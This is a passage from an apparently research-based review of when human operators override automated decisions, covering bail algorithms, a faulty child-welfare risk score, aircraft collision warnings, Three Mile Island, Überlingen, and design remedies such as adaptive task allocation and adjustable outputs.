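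For the second problem, the researchers had to estimate how often those low-scoring defendants would have misbehaved if a judge had released all of them. This court assigns defendants to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. For each group of defendants, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The line reached 14.7 per cent misconduct for all defendants and 13.8 per cent for those the algorithm recommended releasing, who made up a little over 80 per cent of the total. So a judge who releases the same share of defendants, 16 per cent of whom misbehave, has done 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm would have.

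By this measure, about 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, but this estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points against 6 for the 90 per cent figure. The 2025 journal version also gives the 90 per cent figure.

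Experienced judges appear to have done worse than chance in choosing whom to release. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 per cent misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if they had released everyone. Releasing everyone would lower the average only if the detained defendants were safer than the released ones. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, so the two figures imply that only about 9 per cent of those they detained would have misbehaved. This estimate is rough, because the uncertainty in the 14.7 per cent figure allows anything from zero to about 20 per cent.

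The judges might have been pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for different kinds of misconduct, and again with each kind weighted by its cost to society, and got similar results. They also tried a more sophisticated algorithm, which outperformed about 95 per cent of the judges.

### What the better judges did

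The share of judges who beat the algorithm is uncertain and could be close to zero or as high as a fifth. The data on each judge were too noisy to identify the best ones reliably, so the researchers took a group who had probably done better and compared them with the rest. Judges' performance was fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.64 between the earlier and later halves of their cases, so the differences between them were not just luck.

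The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at the same levels of risk and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the better group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

The main difference seems to have been how judges used information that the algorithm did not have. The researchers modelled each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The predicted decisions of both groups were about equally good, and slightly worse than the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the other judges' were worse, so whatever else the judges considered improved the first group's decisions and worsened the second's.

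The weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as being a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

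Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate did not change significantly after such cases. The weaker judges were giving too much attention to a case that had almost no bearing on the next defendant, so inattention is a poor explanation for these overrides.

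The judges had the authority to override but little information or time. They usually decided before the hearing, from a short report, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. They had little chance to learn from their mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects a recommendation to release someone, that person stays in jail, so the error is never discovered. If a judge wrongly releases someone, a different judge generally hears any new case.

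Judges may also consider how an error would affect them personally. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime. The losses in the override rule would then include damage to the judge's reputation as well as harm to the public.

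### Call workers and a faulty score

A fault sometimes caused errors in the risk-scoring tool used by a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, the tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's official records. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

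Some inputs wrongly reached the model as zeros, so the displayed score could be too high or too low, although usually it was right or close. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the displayed scores and with what the workers did.

Workers overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory flags, and 43 per cent of those that appeared only because of the fault. They were better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of the underestimated cases for investigation, but about 30 per cent of the others. They were about as likely to investigate a case that should have carried a mandatory flag whatever score they saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

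A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the model's corrected score, which may also be mistaken. Social workers' later visits to the families provide a partial check. In the same 11 to 15 band, social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of the visited families whose scores had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the other families they visited.

The call workers may not have noticed errors in the scores. Even if they had ignored the scores completely and judged each family from the call and the records, they would have disagreed with a score more often when it was wrong. But they investigated 71 per cent of the highest-risk cases after the tool arrived, compared with 58 per cent before, so they did not ignore the scores completely. They seem to have given the scores some weight while still forming their own view, as a useful reviewer should.

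The studies of call workers and judges used different standards, so their results don't necessarily conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges predicted better than a working algorithm, which is a much harder test. The call workers might have failed it too, since many of the 34 per cent of flags they rejected may have been correct.

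Errors in the hotline's scores were also easier to catch. A worker could open the records and find the history missing from the calculation, but a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will appear in court next month. The workers had also heard the call and had learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well.

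Overrides may be worth allowing to reduce disparities as well as to improve accuracy. In a later version of the hotline study, Fogliato and colleagues found that the workers' decisions produced much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

### Collision warnings in Europe

Pilots may have only seconds to decide whether to follow an automated instruction. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It first alerts the pilots to traffic. If a collision seems possible, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate to give the two crews compatible instructions. Some newer aircraft can carry out an advisory automatically, but pilots normally fly it themselves, and standard procedure is to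 start within five seconds.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, EUROCONTROL's Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and scored the pilots' responses in two ways.

| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
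| **Followed** | 38% | 55% |
| **Too weak** | 24% | 31% |
| **No response** | Not separated | 9% |
| **Opposite** | 34% | 1% |
| **Excessive** | 5% | 4% |
| **Advisories scored** | 1,032 | 894 |

Neither method covers all 1,176 advisories. For 144 of them, the radar data did not include the speed limit the pilot had to respect. The overall figures for method B also omit some shorter instructions to level off, but a breakdown that includes them gives the same 55 per cent.

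Method A tests only whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. Method B also accounts for the aircraft's initial vertical speed, the pilot's reaction time and normal acceleration. The difference matters most when an aircraft is nearing its assigned altitude quickly and the advisory is to level off. In such cases the average vertical speed was more than 2,100 feet a minute. If a pilot climbing at that speed takes five seconds to react and then slows the climb at the standard rate, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute eight seconds after the advisory. Method A can count this as a response in the opposite direction, although the pilot is doing what the advisory requires.

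The difference is easily lost when others repeat the results. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), warned that 34 per cent of pilots had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski think method A probably overcounts these responses, but say they would need data recorded on board the aircraft to be sure.

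A pilot who responds weakly or late to an instruction to climb has accepted it but carried it out badly, so such cases are not deliberate overrides. The most likely overrides are the cases classified under method B as no response or an opposite response, about 10 per cent of the total. But the study did not examine these pilots' reasons, and some may have been startled or confused, or had the other aircraft in sight.

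Pilots did not respond, or responded in the opposite direction, to 72 of 270 instructions to climb or descend (27 per cent), but to only 14 of 624 instructions to level off (2 per cent). A pilot told to level off is usually about to do so anyway, whereas an instruction to climb or descend may mean leaving the altitude that the controller assigned. Of the 38 aircraft already flying level when told to climb or descend, 24 did not respond.

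Pilots may not comply with advisories because, like Westin's air traffic controllers, they are readier to accept advice that matches their own plan, or because they hesitate to depart from a controller's clearance. Compliance with instructions to climb and descend was also poor at high altitude, where visual contact is harder, so the common view that pilots ignore low-altitude advisories because they can see the other aircraft can't be the whole explanation.

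### Warnings at normal distances

Pilots do not always need to follow an advisory to avoid a collision. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 advisories recorded around five American metropolitan areas in 2008 and 2009. In the United States, an aircraft flying by instruments is allowed to pass 500 feet above or below one whose pilot is navigating by sight. TCAS treats anything closer than 600 feet vertically as a possible threat, so pilots who obey every rule can still trigger an advisory.

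About 66 per cent of the advisories involved this 500-foot spacing. Another 7 per cent occurred when aircraft were levelling off 1,000 feet apart, because TCAS had no information that they were about to stop climbing or descending. So about three-quarters of all the advisories may have come from normal, safe separation.

About 85 per cent of these advisories required pilots only to keep their present vertical speed within limits or to reduce it. The other 15 per cent, about 4,000 advisories, told them to climb or descend. Olszta and Olson concluded that TCAS was mostly working as intended, because a reminder not to climb is useful when another aircraft is 500 feet above.

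Pilots could still learn from these advisories, as from false alarms, that a warning usually means nothing is wrong. If a pilot ignores one and nothing happens, the outcome seems to confirm that ignoring it was safe. But the study contains no evidence on what pilots learned.

Pilots would be wrong to apply that lesson to every kind of advisory. Olszta and Olson cite monitoring data in which instructions to climb or descend made up about 35 per cent of all advisories. If that proportion holds here, only about a third of the instructions to climb or descend came from encounters with normal separation, compared with nearly three-quarters of advisories overall. A pilot who dismisses all advisories equally shows what Lee and See call a lack of specificity.

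Even a high rate of unnecessary instructions would not justify ignoring them. If missing a necessary climb does 10,000 times as much harm as making an unnecessary one, under the override rule the pilot should refuse only when more than 99.99 per cent sure that the instruction is unnecessary. A pilot who can see one aircraft can't be that sure, because a different one may have triggered the advisory.

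Many European airline pilots have little experience of advisories to learn from. Michalski and Drozdowski's data contain 1,256 initial advisories, including short ones, in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years. Frequent harmless warnings may be a problem for some American pilots, but the rarity of warnings is probably a bigger problem in Europe.

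### Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described what followed in its report that October.

Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling water, and within a few seconds a relief valve opened. The reactor shut down automatically at about eight seconds. The pressure then fell, and the valve should have closed at about 13 seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out when the power holding the valve open went off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light's circuit did not detect the valve's actual position.

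After about two minutes, the pressure was so low that emergency pumps started automatically, forcing in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. This was the right response to a leak. However, the operators had no gauge for how much water covered the reactor core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. The open valve was at the top of this tank, and water surged up towards it, so the level rose even as the system lost water.

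The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control. About four and a half minutes into the accident, one operator shut down one of the two emergency pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. A minute later, the water in the cooling system began to boil.

Eight minutes into the accident, an operator discovered that two closed valves were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators, and opened them. This fixed a real fault but did not stop the leak. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. At 5.14 a.m. they began shutting down the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating badly because they were pumping steam as well as water. They had shut down all four by 5.41.

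At 6.22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, somebody closed a second valve in line with the stuck one, and the leak stopped. The operators took almost another hour to restore the emergency cooling. Later examination showed that about half the core had melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

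This override was wrong, but the operators had reasons for it. As on Air France 447, the instrument readings were misleading. Written procedures and training had led the operators to expect pressure and pressuriser level to fall together in a leak, and their training simulator could not reproduce a rising level with falling pressure. When the two readings conflicted, they believed the level, which they had learned to control.

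The temperature of the pipe beyond the relief valve could also have revealed the leak. It was unusually high, but the operators discounted it because an earlier, small leak had kept the pipe hot for some time.

Time pressure helps to explain why the operators cut the flow in the first few minutes, but not why the mistake lasted for more than two hours. By then, they had settled on an explanation and were interpreting new evidence to fit it.

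### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, near Überlingen. One was a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people, many of them children. The other was a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots. Both had working collision avoidance systems.

The 2004 report by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, describes a controller in Zurich who was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested. He was also guiding a delayed flight towards another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and disrupted the telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

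| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| **50** | Both crews receive a traffic alert |
| **43** | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| **36** | The Tupolev's crew receive an advisory to climb, and the Boeing's crew an advisory to descend |
| **29** | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| **22** | The Boeing's advisory changes to a faster descent |
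| **13** | The Boeing's crew report their descent to the controller |
| **8** | The Tupolev's advisory changes to a faster climb |
| **0** | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when they received their first advisory, which was to climb. A co-pilot pointed this out, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their own advisory to descend, so both aircraft descended towards the same point.

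The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute to choose between two sources of instructions. The controller had spoken first, and they had already started to obey him. He then repeated the instruction and told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. They could have concluded that he wanted them to avoid a third aircraft that their system had not detected.

They also had no clear rule to settle the conflict. The airline's manual described TCAS as an additional aid, and the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against collisions. The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS, and the manufacturer's and operators' instructions, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Obeying the controller is a reasonable mistake if pilots believe that he has the final say.

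The Boeing's crew had the same type of system and as little time, but they received no conflicting instruction from the controller and followed their advisory. The crews also differed in their training and manuals, so the comparison doesn't prove that the conflicting instruction caused the override. Still, the override can be explained without assuming that the Tupolev's crew disliked automation.

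### Does lost participation help to explain these overrides?

The operators at Three Mile Island spent much of their working time monitoring a plant that ran automatically, so Bainbridge would expect them to have an incomplete picture of the process when they had to intervene. But the light and water level would also have misled someone running the emergency pumps by hand. The operators knew how to change the flow, and did so because they were trying to control the pressuriser as they had been taught.

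Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio power station with a reactor from the same manufacturer, had already made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and they cut back the emergency water when the pressuriser level rose. The core survived because they found the open valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. The repeated error suggests that the instruments and training the two crews had in common were at fault. Lost participation may also have contributed, because both crews supervised similar automation.

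The way the leak ended is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the operators were too little involved. An operator at the control panel said the suggestion to close the second valve came from a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift and had taken less part in the night's decisions than anyone else in the room. If his fresh view helped, the others were hindered more by commitment to an explanation than by detachment.

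The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen were paying attention. The cockpit recording shows them discussing the other aircraft on their display for well over a minute before the controller spoke. They overrode the advisory because they left the decision to the controller, not because they wanted to take it back from a machine.

The controller more plausibly lost his part in the decision. Once the two crews received their advisories, TCAS was directing the avoidance manoeuvre, but nothing on his screen showed him this. He missed the Boeing crew's report and had no way to know that his instruction contradicted the advisory. He still had the authority to give orders but lacked the information he needed to give the right ones. This practical loss of participation contributed to the collision, but he may still have felt fully in control, since the Tupolev was descending as he had asked.

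None of these sources measured how much control people felt they had. The researchers did not ask the judges how much influence they thought they had, the hotline study relied on past records, and radar data do not record what pilots felt. The accident investigators had interviews or cockpit recordings, but they were trying to establish what people knew and did. A weak sense of agency might have contributed to some of these overrides, but the evidence can be explained without it.

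The hotline comes closest to providing a test of the idea. Its mandatory flag took away some of the workers' authority once a family's placement score reached 18. Families scoring 17 and 18 should have nearly the same risk, so comparing how often workers overrode the score in each group could show how losing authority affects their decisions. Researchers would also have to ask the workers how much say they thought they had, to find out whether felt control was the reason.

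## Ways to restore participation, and what they achieve

If operators miss errors because they have lost their role in the work, restoring some of that role should help. Designers have tried handing the task back for short periods, letting people adjust the machine's outputs, announcing what the machine is about to do, and tailoring its advice to how each person works. Others have done the opposite, letting the machine carry out its decisions unless someone stops it.

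These remedies are hard to compare because researchers measured different outcomes. Some counted the failures people caught, while others recorded how often people accepted the machine's advice. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good or people can still recognise bad advice.

### Handing the task back

Adaptive task allocation means reassigning tasks between person and computer during the work. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation like the earlier ones, with a computer monitoring the engines. After 40 minutes, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes, then handed it back. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly had to take it over. The comparison groups left the engines to the computer for the full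 90 minutes.

Every group caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both adaptive groups caught significantly more, even though the computer was doing the task again.

This is good evidence that taking part in a task can improve later monitoring of it, but it doesn't show that people paid more attention because they felt more in control. Ten minutes with the engine gauges would also have reminded them where to look and how often something goes wrong. Any change of routine might also help, since people in the earlier flight simulations monitored better when the computer's reliability kept changing. Researchers could test whether control matters by having some people only watch the gauges for the ten minutes.

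A later experiment, which Mouloua also worked on, did not find the same benefit. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) returned the monitoring task to people halfway through, but this had no significant effect on their detection of failures. The experiment had only 60 participants spread over several groups, so it could have missed a real benefit. But people's monitoring differed significantly between the old and new versions of the simulation software, so the design of the display and task may matter more than a period of manual work.

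In 2021, Avril, Cegarra and colleagues reported how people divided their gaze during 90 minutes of similar work, with automation at four levels of reliability. Without manual periods, people whose automation always worked looked at it less over time, while those whose automation never worked looked at it more. Planned manual periods made both trends much weaker.

This result is mixed. People should monitor automation that never works, but their monitoring increased less when they had manual periods. Monitoring perfect automation catches no failures, although an operator cannot know in advance that a perfect record will continue. The manual periods seem to have made people's attention steadier without directing it to where it was most needed.

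Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, improved safety-related measures, such as responses to failures, by about 0.30, and reduced workload by about 0.50. These rough averages don't isolate the effect of handing work back to the operator, because many adaptive systems take work away when the operator is busy, which lowers workload without increasing participation.

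The benefits were largest when the operator's state, such as a high workload, triggered the change, and smallest and least consistent when poor performance triggered it. Johnson suggests that operators may worry about the machine taking over whenever they perform poorly. The 1996 experiment successfully used poor performance as a trigger, but it gave poor performers more work instead of less.

Manual periods might also preserve skill, but none of the 35 studies measured this over the long term. Two tested manual performance afterwards. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

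Handing the task back to the operator can do harm if they do it worse than the machine. Suppose 120 faults occur in an hour and the computer misses six of them. A complacent operator catches two of the six, so four get through. If the operator instead does the task by hand for the first ten minutes, they might miss two of the 20 faults. They are then more alert for the rest of the hour and catch three of the five faults the computer misses. Four faults still get through, even though the operator now catches 60 per cent of the computer's misses instead of 33 per cent. The manual period reduces the total only if the operator makes fewer mistakes by hand or stays alert for longer than an hour.

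### Letting people adjust the output

An operator who cannot take the task back may still be able to change the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had shown that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. Their 2018 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this remedy. Participants predicted how well American high-school students had done in a maths test, and earned more if they were accurate. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32 per cent chose it, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points.

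In another experiment, with 816 people, the researchers varied the size of the permitted change.

| Permitted change | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 47% | None |
| **Up to 2 points** | 68% | 1.3 points |
| **Up to 5 points** | 71% | 2.6 points |
| **Up to 10 points** | 71% | 5.0 points |

People were almost as willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts by at most two points as when they could change them by up to ten. The published version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* concludes that they wanted some control over the forecast but not necessarily more of it. They may have responded to having any control at all, like the students who thought they had chosen their vigilance task.

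People who could adjust the predictions were also more accurate, but mainly because more of them used the model. Their changes often made its predictions worse. In another experiment, people who had to use the model's first ten predictions unchanged did significantly better than people who could change them freely.

Everyone then chose a method for ten more predictions. The average error was about 18 points for people who used the model unaltered or adjusted it by up to 10 points, about 20 for those who adjusted it freely, and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the figures give a rough idea of how the remedy works. If 47 per cent of people use the model unaltered and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is about 21.5 points. It falls to about 20 if 70 per cent use the model with small adjustments,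 and to about 18 if everyone has to use it unaltered. Allowing small adjustments therefore helps when people are free to reject a good model, but an employer who can require them to use it might get more accurate results without any adjustments.

A small limit also prevents the large corrections that matter most in high-stakes work. If a prediction is 40 points off and an operator can move it by only two, the error will still be at least 38. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduced errors but their small ones did not help, so a tight limit would have blocked the useful adjustments.

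Letting people change a model's predictions without limit does not make the predictions more accurate if people have nothing to add. In a task about airline passengers, 77 per cent of people chose to use the model when they could change half of its predictions as much as they liked, compared with 47 per cent when they could not change any. However, the predictions of the group that could make changes were no more accurate than those of the group that could not.

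*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar increase in use among 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Of those who could not change the model's predictions, 51 per cent chose to use the model, and the group's average error was 128 bikes. Of those who could change each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 74 per cent chose it, and the average error was 110. Showing some people graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day had no significant effect on their choice or accuracy.

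Sixty-eight people in the bicycle experiment beat the model, and all but one had seen its predictions. Some may have recognised its mistakes, but small changes to a good forecast will also sometimes improve it by luck.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared control over the outcome with control over the process, meaning how the model is built. They only partly replicated the finding that letting people adjust outputs reduces aversion, and noted that the original results were hard to reproduce. People were more willing to use a model if they could choose its training algorithm, but not if they could change its inputs. Control over both process and outcome worked no better than control over one.

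A general wish for control does not easily explain this pattern. Changing a model's inputs seems to give people at least as much influence as choosing between training algorithms, which many of them probably knew little about.

### Announcing, matching and explaining advice

Operators may feel more in control if they know what the machine is about to do. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018), Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested this with people supervising an aircraft. Messages announcing the system's next action improved their performance and made them more willing to accept the system.

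The researchers theorise that such messages restore a sense of control, but the messages also gave people useful information and time to prepare. If an autopilot announces a left turn, the pilot can look left before the aircraft moves, and can stop the turn if the announcement comes early enough. An announcement that comes too late for that might make the pilot feel involved without giving them any influence. Varying the time between the announcement and the action would help separate the feeling of control from the practical benefit.

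MAHALO, the European project behind the experiment described earlier with Italian and Swedish air traffic controllers, tried both tailoring advice to individuals and explaining it. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand so that Westin and colleagues could train a model on each person's solutions. This produced too little data, and most controllers were inconsistent, so the researchers based each controller's personal advice on whatever patterns they could find.

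Four to six weeks later, the controllers received this personal advice, group advice or optimised advice. The screen showed the recommended heading alone, with a diagram of the unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a written explanation that included how far apart the aircraft would pass.

The personal advice did not always suit controllers best. In one Italian scenario, controllers changed the planned distance between the aircraft by an average of 1.6 nautical miles after receiving the supposedly personal advice, but by 0.5 after the optimised advice. In another, when the optimised advice came with the full explanation, controllers who usually kept aircraft about as far apart as it proposed mostly kept the proposed distance, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles.

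An explanation can be useful even if it lowers acceptance, because it should also help operators reject bad advice. But the trials measured how much controllers agreed with the advice, not whether they could recognise unsafe advice. A controller may disagree with sound advice because they prefer a wider gap between aircraft.

In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew 20 design guidelines from the project. They conclude that people don't need an explanation as long as the system is doing the right thing. This doesn't much help operators who need an explanation to tell whether the system is right.

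They also warn that a system that only imitates a controller could perform worse than one that looks for the best solution. Imitation could also weaken oversight, because controllers are unlikely to notice their own mistakes when the system copies them.

Another guideline is to give advice before controllers have decided what to do. This may make the advice easier to accept, but it removes an independent check. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated cases, with advice from a supposed AI system either before or after they gave their own judgment. Incorrect advice affected their judgments. An operator who decides first can compare the advice with their own view, although a busy controller may not have time to decide twice.

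### Letting the machine act

These remedies all depend on the operator being able to improve on the machine's decisions. If the machine is more accurate than the operator, and the operator has no time to think, it may be safer to let the machine act on its own.

The best case for automatic execution comes from collision avoidance. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot to fly a resolution advisory, as IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* recommends, but on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly it. Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, describes automatic execution as a proposed answer to pilots' "surprisingly low" compliance.

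An autopilot can correct poor flying without overruling the pilot's judgment. Airbus cites a 2021 EUROCONTROL study in which crews correctly followed only 33.7 per cent of instructions to climb or descend. In another 44.2 per cent of cases, they changed the aircraft's path but did not reach the target. Most of those crews would presumably not have objected to the autopilot flying the manoeuvre properly.

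The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs European air traffic research, modelled what would happen if every aircraft with TCAS responded automatically. It found significant benefits if the response began within four seconds. Standard procedure already requires pilots to start responding within five seconds, so much of the benefit probably comes from autopilots responding every time and with the right strength.

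A rule like the earlier one for single overrides can show when operators should be able to override at all. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that operators catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override. *W* and *C* are again the losses from accepting a wrong output and overriding a correct one. If operators' corrections always work, letting them override is worthwhile when

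*e* × *h* × *W* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *C*

Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, and operators catch half of the wrong outputs but also override 10 per cent of the correct ones. In 1,000 outputs, they prevent half an error on average and cause about 100. Letting them override is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output is at least about 200 times as bad as overriding a correct one. With collision warnings, either mistake can end in a collision, so the ratio is probably much lower.

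Two of the accidents described earlier also support the case for automatic action. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were responding correctly until the operators cut the flow. In Tempe, Volvo's own braking system would probably have prevented the crash if Uber had not disabled it.

One drawback is that an autopilot will fly a faulty advisory as promptly as a good one, and the pilot may have only seconds to recognise the fault. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* points out that, as automation takes over more of the work, its safety depends increasingly on people's reasoning about when to disengage it. Pilots would also get even less practice at the avoidance manoeuvre than they do now. The function Pritchett describes works only when the autopilot is engaged, so a crew flying by hand would still have to carry out a manoeuvre they might meet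 once in ten years.

Automatic execution gives the pilot less scope to override the advisory, though the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot. If a startled pilot freezes, the aircraft still follows the advisory, whereas under the usual procedure freezing has the same effect as rejecting it.

Designers can also reduce unnecessary advisories. Airbus has a second function for this, intended for congested airspace. Fewer false or needless warnings would help pilots whether they or the autopilot carry out the remaining advisories.

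The case for automatic execution is weaker when the operator has time and has information the machine lacks. If Allegheny County had let its risk-scoring tool make the decisions, it would have acted on the faulty scores that call workers rejected. Human control is harder to justify in the bail decisions, because the judges seem to have predicted less accurately than the algorithm, but a court may have reasons other than accuracy for leaving the decision to a judge.

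### Token control

Giving people some control over a machine's decisions makes them more willing to use it but does not help them improve those decisions. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people in Switzerland predict American students' maths scores using recommendations from their choice of an algorithm or another person. Participants knew the two were equally accurate on average. When they had to submit the recommendation unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the algorithm more often, by 7 percentage points, and their average confidence in their predictions rose from 41 to 48 out of 100.

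Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. People were less likely to change a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did change one with a large error, they tended to change it by less. They saw only the information that the model had used, so they lacked what they needed to improve its predictions. The largest errors probably occurred when a student did much better or worse than their profile suggested, and nothing on the screen would have shown that.

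Token control like this may still be useful. Pagliari and colleagues argue that operators who feel too little control may refuse to use a system properly, or at all. If the system performs better than they do, a small adjustment that persuades them to use it can leave everyone better off.

Giving people limited control is deceptive if they believe they have more than they do. In the experiment with a two-point limit, people knew the limit before they chose the model, so they were not misled. They also earned more on average than people who could not adjust the model. It would be deceptive to give operators a control that did nothing and let them think it worked.

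An employer can also be honest with operators but mislead the people affected by the decisions. Suppose an office scores benefit claims from 0 to 100, pays those that score at least 50, and lets reviewers move each score by up to two points. A reviewer can change the outcome for someone who scores 49 but not for someone who scores 41. If only 3 per cent of claims are close enough to the line for an adjustment to matter, reviewers cannot change the outcome of the other 97 per cent. The reviewers may understand this, but the office would mislead claimants if it said that every claim had been reviewed by someone who could change the result. It would also be unfair to blame reviewers for results they could not change.

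Token control may also make people too tolerant of errors. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people who had to use the model unaltered became less satisfied and less confident in the process after learning how large the errors were. People who could adjust the predictions did not, even though their predictions were no more accurate. This tolerance helps if the model is still the best option, but an operator who reacted the same way might be slow to report a model that had begun to fail. The researchers tested only two fairly accurate models and acknowledge that people might not be willing to use a much worse one.

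Controllers in the Swedish MAHALO trials had more than token control, because they could reject the advice completely and solve the conflict another way. Cocchioni and colleagues think this flexibility is worth a slight loss of performance, since controllers bear the final responsibility. That is a judgment, but this freedom is easier to defend than a two-point limit because controllers could use it to correct a serious mistake.

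An office could measure how much control its reviewers have by counting the decisions they could have changed. It could then check a sample of the changes they made against later evidence to see whether those changes improved the results.

The table lists what researchers have measured for each main remedy.

| Remedy | Link it acts on | Outcome shown | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand the task back for a short period** | From participation to attention | People detected more failures in one experiment, with no significant effect in another | More errors if the operator is worse at the task than the machine |
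| **Let people adjust outputs** | From participation to acceptance | More people used the model, and average accuracy usually improved | Changes often make good outputs worse, and tight limits prevent large corrections |
| **Announce the next action** | From information to felt control | Better acceptance and performance | Another message to read, which may come too late to act on |
| **Match advice to the individual** | From advice to override | Mixed effects on acceptance | The system may copy the operator's mistakes |
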